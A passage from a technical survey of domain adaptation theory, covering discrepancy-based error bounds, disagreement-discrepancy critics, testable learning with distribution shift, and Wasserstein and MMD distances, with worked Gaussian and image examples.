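| Learned compression | 0.211 | 0.07 | 21.6% |

A linear discriminator using the raw features could tell the two kinds of text apart with an error of only about 5%, so the distance was close to its maximum. The random and learned compressions both cut the distance by almost 90%. But the random compression also destroyed the information that the tagger needed, and the tagger's target error more than doubled. The learned compression kept most of that information and reduced the target error by 3.7 percentage points, which is modest compared with the drop in the distance.

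Domain-adversarial networks learn the representation and the classifier together. As Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019) explain in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, an encoder computes the features, a label classifier uses them to predict the labels of source inputs, and a domain classifier learns to distinguish source features from target features. Training adjusts the encoder to make the label classifier more accurate and the domain classifier less accurate. If it succeeds, the source error and the distance are both small. KL-guided domain adaptation (2022) has the same aim but penalises the KL divergence between the source and target features instead of training a domain classifier.

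Johansson and colleagues prove that using a representation can't increase the discrepancy, just as it can't increase a KL divergence, but that it can't reduce the joint error either. Every classifier that works through the representation is also a classifier on the raw inputs, so using a representation amounts to using a smaller H, with fewer pairs of classifiers that could disagree and fewer candidates for h*.

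In the shifted Gaussian example, a representation that keeps only the first coordinate reduces TV to 0.040 and leaves λ at zero, which is ideal. Keeping only the second coordinate gives the same TV, but λ rises to 0.86 because that coordinate carries no information about the label. This mistake would show up in the source error, which would be at least 45%.

Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which a learner would not notice that its representation makes it fail on the target. The source is uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. The target is uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. The rule "1 between −½ and 1½" is perfect on both, so λ is zero for a class that contains intervals. A representation that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input makes both distributions uniform between 0 and 1, so every distance between them is zero. But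 the source label is now 1 above ½, and the target label is 1 below ½. Any classifier is wrong on exactly one of the two at each point. Its source and target errors therefore add up to 1, which raises λ from 0 to 1 and means that a learner with zero source error is wrong on every target input.

Replacing each target input x with 2 − x instead would have worked perfectly, because it matches the labels as well as the distributions. Domain-adversarial training gives both representations the same score, because it can measure only the source error and the distance between the distributions. The two representations in the quadrant example also score the same, because keeping either coordinate makes the distributions identical and allows zero source error.

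Matching the features does predictable damage when the two distributions contain the classes in different proportions. Wu and colleagues give the example of a source with 50% dogs and 50% cats and a target with 25% dogs and 75% cats. If the features have exactly the same distribution, the classifier must answer "dog" equally often on both. With no source errors, it answers "dog" for half of the target images, although only a quarter show dogs, so its target error is at least 25%. The argument extends to imperfect matching, because the frequency of any answer differs between the two by at most the TV between the features:

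source error + target error ≥ change in the share of dogs − TV(source features, target features)

Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same kind with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS. When the labels differ by more than the features do,

source error + target error ≥ ½ ( √JS(labels) − √JS(features) )²

If the features match perfectly and the source error is zero, the target error is at least half the JS divergence between the label distributions. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from this that methods of this type are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. In the cats and dogs example, this bound is only about 2%, compared with 25% from counting, but both results show that better matching can force a higher error.

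Wu and colleagues propose the weaker requirement that the density ratio of target features to source features not exceed some limit. In the cats and dogs example, a limit of 1.5 is enough because the share of cats rises from 50% to 75%. If the same features also have the same labels in both domains, the target error is at most 1.5 times the source error. But unlabelled data can't show whether the labels match, so this requirement solves the problem with class proportions but not the one in Zhao and colleagues' example.

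### Shared structure in place of closeness

Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, drop the distance. They observe that many models work well on targets far from their training data, where bounds based on discrepancy rarely guarantee high accuracy. Their theory assumes that some representation in a known collection connects S and T, which may have no inputs in common.

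That representation must meet three conditions. It must keep everything needed to classify the source as well as possible, with a gap between the classes. It must place every target input close to some source input, relative to the size of that gap. And source and target inputs that end up close together must have the same best label. A classifier can then label each target input by a vote among its nearest source examples in the feature space, and with enough source data, its error gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible target error.

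The hard part is finding the right representation, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues work out what data this requires. Labelled source data are enough if every representation that preserves accuracy on the source also meets the other two conditions. Unlabelled target data can rule out representations that leave target inputs far from all source inputs. If a representation preserves source accuracy and keeps target inputs near source inputs, but places inputs with different labels close together, only target labels can rule it out.

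The quadrant example, with a gap added between the quadrants, is of this last kind. Without target labels, keeping the horizontal coordinate looks as good as keeping the vertical one. But the two resulting classifiers disagree on every target input, so one labelled target example is enough to choose between them. The discrepancy is 1 throughout and does not reflect how easy the problem is to solve.

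In general, the number of target labels needed depends on the collection's "distance dimension", as the paper calls it. This is the VC dimension of all comparisons of the form "are these two inputs farther apart than those two?", with one comparison rule for each representation. For representations that keep K out of D coordinates, the distance dimension is at most K log D, so adding irrelevant coordinates only slightly increases the number of labels needed. For linear projections, the upper bound is D², which is more than 20 billion for a large image.

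These guarantees hold in the limit of large samples. They do not give an error bound for a particular model to compare with 50% or 100%, because the amount of source data required depends on the unknown distributions. Unlabelled data also cannot confirm the third condition, because it concerns target labels.

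## Distances tied to one trained classifier

The discrepancy is large in high dimensions because it covers every pair of classifiers in H, including pairs nobody would train. But training has usually finished by the time someone needs a bound, so only one classifier's error matters. The proof in the previous section compares that classifier, h, only with h*, the member of H with the smallest joint error. Since h* is unknown, the distance must cover every classifier in H that could be h*, but h can stay fixed.

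Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, call the resulting distance the disparity discrepancy:

disparity(h) = largest value of T(h ≠ h′) − S(h ≠ h′), for h′ in H

The classifier h′ is the critic. It tries to agree with h on the source and disagree with it on the target. The bound keeps its earlier form,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + disparity(h) + λ

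and so does the proof, because the only step that uses the distance concerns the pair h and h*. The disparity discrepancy can't exceed the discrepancy, and finding one critic is easier than finding the worst pair.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a version for classifiers that score each class. It replaces the 0-1 loss with a margin loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and falls to 0 as the correct class's lead over the runner-up grows to a chosen size. A larger required lead reduces the allowance for sampling error but raises the measured source loss, because more correct answers count as partly wrong.

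### The shifted Gaussian example with a critic

Let H again be all linear classifiers, and take a colour image with 150,528 values. The classifier h uses only the first coordinate. T is shifted by 0.1 standard deviations in that coordinate, but by 38.8 in the direction in which all the other coordinates increase together.

The best critic tilts the boundary of h by about 4.3 degrees towards that direction. Both boundaries pass through the centre of the source, so the critic and h disagree on 4.3/180, or 2.4%, of source inputs. On the target, the tilt has the same effect as moving the threshold on the first coordinate from 0 to about 2.9, so the critic outputs 0 almost everywhere. It therefore disagrees with h on 53.7% of target inputs, which is nearly every input that h labels 1. The disparity is 0.537 − 0.024 ≈ 0.51. The true rule is linear, so λ is zero, and the bound is 0.05 + 0.51 ≈ 0.56.

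| Coordinates | Bound from all linear pairs | Bound from one classifier and a linear critic | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 37% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 105% | 50% | 5% |
| 150,528 | 105% | 56% | 5% |

With the classifier fixed, the bound stays below 100% in any number of dimensions and approaches a limit of about 59%. From about 10,000 coordinates, however, it is no better than the 50% error of random guessing. The limit is this low partly by chance, because the critic ends up assigning one label to the whole target and h happens to split the target almost evenly. If h had the same source error but predicted 1 for 90% of source inputs, a similar critic would push the bound to about 95%.

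### Critics that must fit the source labels

The tilted critic gets about 5% of source labels wrong. If we believe that some classifier in H is nearly perfect on both distributions, this critic can't be that classifier, so we don't need to guard against it.

Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, therefore admit only classifiers whose source error is at most r. The localised disparity discrepancy is

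disparity_r(h) = largest value of T(h ≠ h′) − S(h ≠ h′), for h′ in H with source error at most r

and a companion version takes the maximum over pairs that both meet this condition. Either can replace the ordinary discrepancy in the bound as long as r is greater than λ, because h* then meets the condition too. (In the version with pairs, h must also meet it.)

In the Gaussian example λ is zero, so any positive r is valid. At 150,528 coordinates, r = 1% lowers the bound from 56% to about 39%, and r = 0.1% lowers it to about 10%. A small change in what the critic may do therefore produces a large gain, but the gain depends entirely on λ, which nobody can measure without target labels. If λ is actually 2%, a bound computed with r = 0.1% may be false. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a larger r is safer but gives a larger distance.

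Unlike the ordinary discrepancy, the localised discrepancy also depends on the direction of the shift. Suppose the correct rule is a threshold at 0.5, the source is uniform between 0.45 and 0.55, and the target is uniform between 0 and 1. The ordinary discrepancy is 0.9, but the localised version with pairs is zero for small r. The source data lie so close to the threshold that any two classifiers that fit them have nearly the same threshold, and they disagree less often on the target than on the source. Swapping the source and target leaves the ordinary discrepancy at 0.9 but raises the localised one to 18r, or 0.18 for r = 1%.

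In another of their examples, the source is uniform on a square and the target is uniform on a horizontal line through its middle. The label depends on the horizontal coordinate. The line has no area, so TV is 1 and KL(T||S) is infinite. The ordinary discrepancy for linear classifiers is also 1, but the localised discrepancy is zero for every r below 1/4. Learning from the line and predicting on the square is much harder, and the localised discrepancy in that direction is 1.

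### Replacing the joint error with an assumption about the critic

Rosenfeld and Garg remove λ from the bound altogether. They define the disagreement discrepancy of two classifiers as

Δ(h, h′) = T(h ≠ h′) − S(h ≠ h′)

which is the quantity that the disparity discrepancy maximises. Suppose one true rule, y*, labels both distributions. Disagreement with y* is error, so

target error of h = source error of h + Δ(h, y*)

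This is an exact identity, with nothing lost to inequalities. We can't calculate the last term without target labels, but we can train a critic and calculate Δ(h, h′) for it. The method assumes that the critic does at least as badly by h as the truth does:

Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′)

It is enough that some linear critic on the network's learned features finds at least as large a gap as the true rule would, even if the true rule is not in the critic's class. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is plausible because the critic is trained to make the gap large for a particular classifier, while the true labels are not chosen for that purpose.

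Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ measured source error + measured Δ(h, h′) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) )

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of held-out source and target inputs. With 10,000 of each and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.034. It doesn't depend on the complexity of the critic's class, because the critic is already fixed when it meets the held-out data. With only 68 target inputs, as in some of their tests, it is at least 0.18.

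Evaluating a fixed critic takes little compute, but the result may understate the distance because a better critic may exist. Estimating TV with a domain discriminator has the same weakness, since a poor search for the discriminator makes the shift look small. The assumption therefore has to hold for the critic that training finds.

Rosenfeld and Garg use a drawing to show when this helps. The task is to separate circles from squares with a linear classifier, and the target inputs lie in a different region from the source inputs, with unknown labels. A linear boundary perfectly separates the source points from the target points, so the H-divergence and the discrepancy both give a vacuous bound for every classifier. They then consider two classifiers that both fit the source.

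For the classifier with the widest margin, a sufficiently winding boundary could agree with every source label and reverse every target prediction, but no straight line can. The best linear critic reaches a discrepancy of about 0.5, so the bound is about 50%. For the other classifier, a straight line fits the source equally well and contradicts every target prediction, so the bound is 100%. This bound is reasonable because, if that simple rule were true, it would fit all the evidence and the classifier would be wrong on every target point.

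### An assumption equivalent to its conclusion

If we ignore sampling error, the identity gives the target error as source error plus Δ(h, y*), and the bound limits it to source error plus Δ(h, h′). Subtracting the source error from both leaves Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′), which is the assumption. The bound and the assumption are therefore equivalent, as Rosenfeld and Garg point out, so proving the theorem adds no evidence that the bound is true.

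The theorem does offer a different way to judge whether to believe it. Few people have a useful intuition about whether a network's error on new satellite images is below 40%. They may have a better one about whether the true labels are worse for the network than the worst simple rule that a search can find. This is still a judgement about labels, so unlabelled data can't settle it.

Because of this equivalence, the assumption can also be tested once target labels are available. If the measured error is below the bound by more than sampling error can explain, the assumption must have held for that shift. Rosenfeld and Garg ran this test on shifts with at least 500 target inputs, allowing each test a one-in-a-million chance of error. Excluding features from domain-adversarial training, they could confirm the assumption for 55.7% of these shifts when the critic used the network's full features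 and 25.7% when it used the logits, the network's scores for each class. The assumption may also hold for the other shifts, but by a margin too small to confirm.

### Training a classifier to disagree

Training requires a smooth loss instead of a count of disagreements. For agreement on the source, Rosenfeld and Garg use cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. Negated cross-entropy is a poor loss for disagreement on the target because it has no lower limit. A critic can reduce it without bound by disagreeing with extreme confidence on a few inputs while agreeing on all the rest.

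Their disagreement loss is

log₂( 1 + exp( score of h's answer − average score of the other classes ) )

where the scores are the critic's. It approaches zero when the critic scores h's answer far below the others, so extreme confidence on one input earns almost nothing extra. It is convex in the scores and never lower than the count of disagreements that the critic misses. They train critics from several starting points and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.

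Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that minimising this combination of losses can fail to maximise the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a completely flexible critic. The discrepancy is largest when the critic disagrees with h wherever the target density exceeds the source density. With ten classes and the losses in the form Marchant and colleagues analyse, the loss-minimising critic still agrees with h on inputs up to 1.8 times as common on the target as on the source. Cross-entropy penalises the combined weight of the other nine classes, while the disagreement loss depends only on their average, so the critic agrees with h too often.

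This error makes the bound too low, so the classifier's actual error may exceed it. Marchant and colleagues design a disagreement loss that does match cross-entropy, and with it they found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested.

### The test on eleven image datasets

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 datasets of everyday objects, satellite images and medical scans. The shifts included new hospitals, later years, drawings in place of photographs, and artificial corruptions. They compared the bound with methods that estimate the target error without bounding it. One of these, average thresholded confidence (ATC), sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source inputs below it equals the source error, then uses the share of target inputs below it as the estimate of target error.

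The table leaves out networks with domain-adversarial training. "Coverage" is the share of shifts on which the true error was no higher than the predicted value.

| Method | Coverage | Mean absolute error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Critic on full features | 100% | 0.28 |
| Critic on logits | 98.9% | 0.15 |
| Critic on logits, no sampling allowance | 75.6% | 0.083 |
| ATC | 30.0% | 0.067 |

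The logit version's coverage was close to the 99% implied by its δ of 0.01. Its predictions were off by 15 percentage points on average and were almost always too pessimistic. ATC was more accurate on average but underestimated the error on 70% of shifts, by an average of 8.4 points. An unbiased estimator would underestimate about half the time, so low coverage alone isn't a fair criticism of ATC, but coverage of 30% shows an optimistic bias. Rosenfeld and Garg also raised ATC's predictions by an amount learned from the other datasets. When this adjusted version had the same average error as the critic, 15 points, its coverage was 94.4%, and its remaining underestimates still averaged almost 9 points.

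The choice of critic class matters here, as the choice of H did before. Logits carry less information than full features, so critics built on logits form a smaller class and give a tighter bound. Restricting the features further, to a few of their main directions of variation, eventually made the bound false on many shifts, because no critic in the smaller class disagreed with the classifier on the shifted data as much as the true labels did.

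With domain-adversarial training, coverage of the logit version fell to 75%, a failure Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted. Any critic h′ can serve as a domain discriminator that guesses "target" when it disagrees with h and "source" when it agrees. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, its accuracy is (1 + Δ(h, h′))/2. Domain-adversarial training changes the features until discriminators do little better than chance. If no discriminator in the relevant class can exceed 55% accuracy, no critic's discrepancy can exceed 0.10, whatever the true error is.

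In the extreme case, the representation from Zhao and colleagues matches the features perfectly but reverses the labels. Every critic then has a discrepancy of zero, so a classifier with no source error gets a bound of zero. Training has removed the differences that a critic would use to detect the reversal, so critics are least trustworthy on features that have been optimised to look alike.

### Discounting the overlap

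In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) try to make the bound less pessimistic. Where source and target inputs overlap, the training loss rewards the critic for both agreeing and disagreeing with h, and they found that the resulting critics disagree more than necessary. Their overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD) counts disagreement only outside the overlap.

This also assumes that h's errors within the overlap contribute no more to its target error than to its source error, on the grounds that h has seen plenty of labelled examples there. The assumption can fail when a kind of input appears in both distributions but is much more common in the target. For example, the earlier classifier is wrong on exactly the photographs with a yellow pixel, which contribute 1 percentage point to its source error and 50 to its target error.

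In practice, Mishra and Liu train a domain classifier and weight the disagreement loss on each target input by the estimated probability that the input came from the target, rather than drawing a sharp border around the overlap. An accurate domain classifier would give the yellow photographs a weight of 0.98, so the critic could still disagree on them. A poor classifier might weight them too low, and Mishra and Liu suspect that overestimated overlap explains some of their method's failures.

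They repeated the earlier tests on most of the same image datasets and added a dataset of online comments. Without domain-adversarial training, ODD on logits reduced the mean absolute error from 0.153 to 0.119, but the bound held on only 93.4% of shifts, down from 98.9%. The theorem allows it to fail on 1%. The formula is no tighter for a given critic. The gain comes from choosing a milder critic, which is the opposite of what Marchant and colleagues recommend. ODD may be preferable for estimating error, but the more hostile critic is the better choice for a guarantee.

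### Learners that may refuse

Training a critic does not show whether a better critic exists. Work on testable learning with distribution shift removes this uncertainty for simple classes of classifiers by assuming a source distribution that is easy to analyze and allowing the learner to decline to output a classifier.

In the definition by Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, the learner receives labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs. It either outputs a classifier or rejects the target. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

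- Soundness: if the learner outputs a classifier, its target error is at most ε, whatever the target distribution is.
- Completeness: if source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner does not reject.

Without the completeness condition, a learner could satisfy the definition by always rejecting. These conditions assume that one rule in H labels both distributions. If none does, the error limit becomes ε plus a constant multiple of λ. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid a term proportional to λ.

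Testing whether S and T are close in TV would take a number of samples exponential in d. The main method instead compares moments, which are averages of products of coordinates, such as the average of x₁, of x₁² or of x₁x₂x₅. The degree of a moment is the number of factors in the product. The learner rejects if any target moment up to a chosen degree differs noticeably from the corresponding source moment. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial p to the source labels, written as +1 and −1, and predicts with the sign of p.

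The method works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial. Its average is a weighted sum of moments, so if the moments match, the average is nearly the same under S and T. The true rule f is not a polynomial, but for many classes there are two polynomials that sandwich it, with p_down ≤ f ≤ p_up at every point and only a small average gap under S. Wherever p has the wrong sign, it differs from f by at least 1. Therefore

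target error ≤ average over T of (p − f)² ≤ 2 × average over T of (p − p_down)² + 2 × average over T of (p_up − p_down)²

Both averages on the right involve only polynomials, so they are about as small on the target as on the source.

Moment matching is a much weaker requirement than closeness in TV. For example, if S is Gaussian and T is uniform on a fixed, very large sample drawn from S, then the TV distance is 1 and KL(T||S) is infinite. The low-degree moments still nearly match, so the learner can accept T and its guarantee holds.

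This approach requires a lot of computation. With 1,000 coordinates, there are about 42 billion moments of degree up to 4. For halfspaces (linear classifiers with any threshold) and a Gaussian source, the required degree grows roughly like 1/ε², and the running time grows roughly like the number of coordinates raised to that degree. For ε = 0.05 and 1,000 coordinates, that is around 10^1200 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent.

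When one halfspace labels both distributions without errors, Klivans and colleagues reduce the exponent to a multiple of ln(1/ε), which is about 3 here. If both labels occur often enough in the training data, the learner can locate the boundary precisely and then check that few target inputs fall where the remaining candidates disagree. If almost every label is the same, the boundary is too far out to locate, so the learner predicts the common label everywhere and uses low-degree moments to check that few target inputs lie that far out. For boundaries through the centre, the time is polynomial in d and 1/ε. For convex sets, however, ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly √d, while any learner that also checks the target inputs needs time exponential in d.

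Another drawback, separate from running time, is that a test can reject a harmless shift, because completeness guarantees acceptance only when there is no shift at all. In the shifted Gaussian example, the moment test rejects the target even with one coordinate because the means differ, although the shift is harmless to the classifier.

In *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) train a classifier, then test a localised discrepancy, which compares that classifier only with others in a chosen neighbourhood. For intersections of halfspaces, the test checks whether the target puts unusually many inputs near the trained classifier's boundary. It accepts a broad family of target distributions, including some far from the source. Where sandwiching polynomials exist, the test instead compares the classifier's Chow parameters,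 which are averages of its output multiplied by products of coordinates.

One can also require a learner to tolerate small shifts in TV, as *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) does. For decision trees built from halfspaces, a tolerance of θ adds 4√θ to the error guarantee, so accepting every target within a TV of 0.01 adds 0.4.

The assumption about the source is hard to drop. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares these learners with PQ learners, which reject individual inputs. A PQ learner may reject at most a share ε of source inputs, and may accept and misclassify at most a share ε of target inputs. If the source can be any distribution, the two tasks are equally hard up to polynomial factors. The reduction uses each rejection as evidence that S and T differ,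 and combines many rejections to find the regions where target inputs dominate. PQ learning of halfspaces was already believed to be intractable, so testable learning of halfspaces without assumptions on the source is believed to be intractable too.

Rejecting individual inputs can be as uninformative as rejecting a whole target. In the Gaussian example with 10,000 coordinates, a PQ learner could reject every input whose coordinates average more than 0.05. It would reject almost no source inputs but almost every target input, so it would make almost no target errors.

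### Shift multiaccuracy

Even with no shift, a bound that adds λ to the source error can be much larger than the true error. In the earlier example with noisy labels, the bound was 60% when the true error was 20%.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the source-error term by changing what the learner aims for. The shift multiaccuracy error of h is

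SMAE(h) = largest value of T(h ≠ f) − (source error of f), for f in H

If it is small, h disagrees with each f on the target hardly more often than f disagrees with the source labels. The definition uses only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Replacing T with S gives the ordinary multiaccuracy error, MAE(h), a notion from complexity theory and algorithmic fairness. Two inequalities connect these quantities to the target error:

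SMAE(h) ≤ MAE(h) + disparity(h)

target error of h ≤ SMAE(h) + λ

The second comes from comparing h with h*, as before. On the target, the two disagree at most as often as the source error of h* plus SMAE(h), and the source and target errors of h* add up to λ. Together the inequalities give

target error ≤ MAE(h) + disparity(h) + λ

Known algorithms can make MAE(h) as small as desired, given a learner that finds near-optimal classifiers in H under the source distribution. This removes the older bound's separate term for the best source error in H.

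In the noisy example, the guarantee improves from 60% to 40%, but it applies to a different classifier, which may be worse. Suppose the noise flips each label independently with probability 20%, and H contains the opposite of each of its classifiers. A classifier with zero multiaccuracy error must then disagree with the best rule on exactly 20% of inputs, as often as the noisy labels do. Its actual error is 32%, compared with 20% for the best rule. Someone who expected little shift would still be better off with the ordinary classifier, despite its looser bound.

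In the shifted Gaussian example with 150,528 coordinates, SMAE for the original classifier is about 0.51. Since λ is zero, the bound falls from 56% to 51%, a drop equal to the source error. The large term remains because the definition still includes the tilted linear rule.

Stavropoulos also uses SMAE(h) ≤ ε as the soundness condition for testable learning. This makes the task at least as hard, up to polynomial factors, as finding near-optimal classifiers under noise without shift. For halfspaces and a Gaussian source, any algorithm that works with approximate averages of the data, such as gradient descent or a moment method, has a running time that grows at least like d to a power proportional to 1/ε. The best known method needs a power of roughly 1/ε². At ε = 0.05, these exponents are about 20 and 400, ignoring constants.

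The joint error remains in the bound, and without target labels a learner still can't tell whether it is 0 or 1.

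## Transport and kernel distances

TV, KL and the discrepancy compare the probabilities that S and T give to the same sets of inputs, and ignore how far apart the inputs are. The Wasserstein distance accounts for this distance between inputs, so it can be small even when S and T have no inputs in common.

Suppose we turn the source distribution into the target by moving probability from one input to another, at a cost equal to the amount moved times the distance. Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, compare this to shipping ore from mines to factories. A plan for the move is called a coupling. It is a joint distribution of pairs (x_S, x_T) in which x_S follows S and x_T follows T. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

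W₁(S, T) = smallest average distance between x_S and x_T, over all couplings

Write g(x) for the classifier's loss at x, and suppose that g is L-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. For any coupling,

target loss − source loss = average of g(x_T) − g(x_S) ≤ L × average distance between x_S and x_T

Choosing the cheapest coupling gives

target loss ≤ source loss + L × W₁(S, T)

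By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, W₁ is also the largest possible difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's averages under S and T. This makes W₁ an IPM, and it means the bound is the best possible when only L is known.

The bound has no joint error term λ because the assumption about g already covers the labels. If only the classifiers are assumed to be Lipschitz, the bound includes λ again. *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017) assumes that every classifier in H has a Lipschitz constant of at most K. The disagreement between two classifiers then has a constant of at most 2K, and the earlier proof bounds the target error by source error + 2K × W₁ + λ.

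In the earlier example of two cameras, one with even brightness levels and the other with odd, TV is 1 but the transport distance is relatively small. If the photographs otherwise match, each of the 150,528 values moves by one level, for a Euclidean distance of 388 levels. Two unrelated photographs whose values differ by 50 levels are 19,400 levels apart.

W₁ can also rank shifts that TV and KL cannot. In *A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes*, Wang, Chang and Wu (2025) trained a model to average four numbers and square the result, using numbers between 0 and 10 with fractional parts below 0.5. Six test sets used fractional parts of at least 0.5, with the range moved up by 0 to 5. TV is 1 for all six, while the Euclidean W₁ rises from 1 to 11, and the model's test loss rose with it.

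### The choice of metric

In the shifted Gaussian example, the optimal transport plan moves every input by the shift itself, so W₁ under Euclidean distance is 0.1 × √d, or 38.8 for a 224 by 224 colour image. If we instead measure the distance between two inputs by their largest difference in any one coordinate, W₁ is 0.1 whatever the dimension. If all pairs of different inputs count as 1 apart, W₁ equals the total variation, as *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) points out.

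Changing the metric also changes which functions are Lipschitz, as *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) points out for image generators. Chen and Xia give a formula that shows this for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the coordinates into a probability. The classifier's Lipschitz constant is a quarter of the length of its weight vector under Euclidean distance, but a quarter of the sum of the absolute weights when distance is the largest difference in any coordinate.

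A classifier with a weight of 4 on the first coordinate and 0 on the rest has a Lipschitz constant of 1 under both metrics, so the constant times W₁ is 38.8 with Euclidean distance and 0.1 with the largest-coordinate distance. If the weights are instead spread evenly over all 150,528 coordinates, with the vector's length still 4, the Euclidean constant stays at 1 but the other rises to 388, and both products are 38.8. The largest-coordinate distance no longer gives a smaller bound, and it shouldn't, because this classifier adds up the small shifts in every coordinate and its average output goes from 0.5 to almost 1.

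The metric therefore has to match what the classifier responds to. Pixel distances are a poor match for most image classifiers, because shifting a photograph by one pixel can change thousands of pixel values a lot without changing what the photograph shows.

### Jumps and steep networks

The 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the error region, but the bound still applies if there is a gap between the inputs the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. In the cats-and-dogs example, suppose colours run from 0 to 1, with red and yellow 1 apart, and the rest of the photograph doesn't depend on the pixel. Raising the share of yellow pixels from 1% to 50% then gives a transport distance of 0.49. For the classifier that is wrong exactly when the pixel is yellow, L is 1 and the bound is 1% + 49% = 50%, which equals the classifier's actual target error.

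Usually there is no gap and no finite L. The standard remedy is to use a larger loss that falls from 1 to 0 over a width w outside the error region, so that L is 1/w. Increasing w reduces L but raises the source loss. The table gives the bound for the shifted Gaussian example with the best width in each case.

| Coordinates | Euclidean W₁ | Bound on target error | Largest-coordinate W₁ | Bound on target error |
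|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 44% | 0.1 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 73% | 0.1 | 44% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.1 | 44% |
| 150,528 | 38.8 | 100% | 0.1 | 44% |

With one coordinate, the TV bound is 9%, so the smoothing makes the bound much looser. The Euclidean bound becomes vacuous at 55 coordinates, and the TV bound at about 1,537. The largest-coordinate bound stays below 50% in every dimension, unlike the TV and KL bounds. But these figures use the true error region, which nobody knows in practice.

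A further difficulty with neural networks is that the usual upper limit on their Lipschitz constant can be very large. This limit is the product of the most that each layer can stretch a distance, so if each of 20 layers can double it, the limit is about a million. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025), which studies Wasserstein distances between distributions over models, notes that this product can grow exponentially with depth and make the generalization bound vacuous.

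The true constant may be far below that limit, but adversarial examples show that it is often large. Suppose an attacker can make a network switch from a right answer to a wrong one, fully confident in both, by changing each value in an image by at most one brightness level out of 255. If values are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and distance is the largest change in any value, L is at least 255. Now let T be the source photographs made one level brighter. W₁ is then 1/255, so L × W₁ is at least 1. The bound is vacuous even if the network classifies the brighter photographs perfectly, because the bound must hold for every shift of that size, including the attacker's.

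### Estimating a transport distance

The obvious estimate of W₁ matches the points of a source sample to those of a target sample so that the average distance between matched points is as small as possible, and takes that average. In high dimensions this estimate is much too large, because even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart. Chen and Xia note that the bias shrinks only like N^(−1/d), where N is the sample size and d is the dimension. Halving it therefore takes 2^d times as much data, which is about a thousand times for d = 10 and 10^15 times for d = 50. *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function* (2026) gives a high-probability bound with the same kind of exponent, using the sum of the input and output dimensions.

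If the data lie near a lower-dimensional set, its dimension replaces d in the exponent, as *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) explains. This greatly reduces the data needed, but with 20 effective dimensions, halving the bias still takes about a million times as much data.

Guarantees that use the full dimension can also be looser than necessary. *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance* (2026) gives an example from MiniBooNE, a particle-physics dataset with 50 coordinates. With about 125,000 samples, the classical guarantee bounds the distance between the sample and the true distribution by 11.77. A new method summarises the data with 100 points and bounds their distance to the true distribution by about 0.53.

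Shen and colleagues estimate the distance using duality instead of matching. They train a network as the 1-Lipschitz function, with a penalty when its gradient doesn't have length 1, and take the difference between its average outputs on the two distributions as the distance. As with the critics in the previous section, a poorly trained network underestimates the shift.

Another way to avoid the problem of high dimension is to transport a single number per example. *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction Under General Distribution Shift* replaces a TV bound on the coverage of prediction sets with a Wasserstein bound based on the distribution of scores. These scores are easy to transport, but they measure how badly a label fits an input, so calculating them on the target requires target labels.

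### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the slow rate altogether. It starts from a kernel, which is a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades. Every kernel comes with a space of functions, built from weighted sums of its bumps, and a norm that measures the size of each function. MMD is the IPM over functions with a norm of at most 1, and it has a simple formula:

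MMD² = average k(x_S, x_S′) + average k(x_T, x_T′) − 2 × average k(x_S, x_T)

where all the draws are independent. If the loss g belongs to the kernel's space, then

target loss ≤ source loss + norm of g × MMD(S, T)

Redko and colleagues derive this inequality while proving their Wasserstein bound. They then replace MMD with W₁, using a distance defined by the kernel, and show that this W₁ is at least as large as MMD. The intermediate MMD bound is therefore at least as tight as the final Wasserstein bound.

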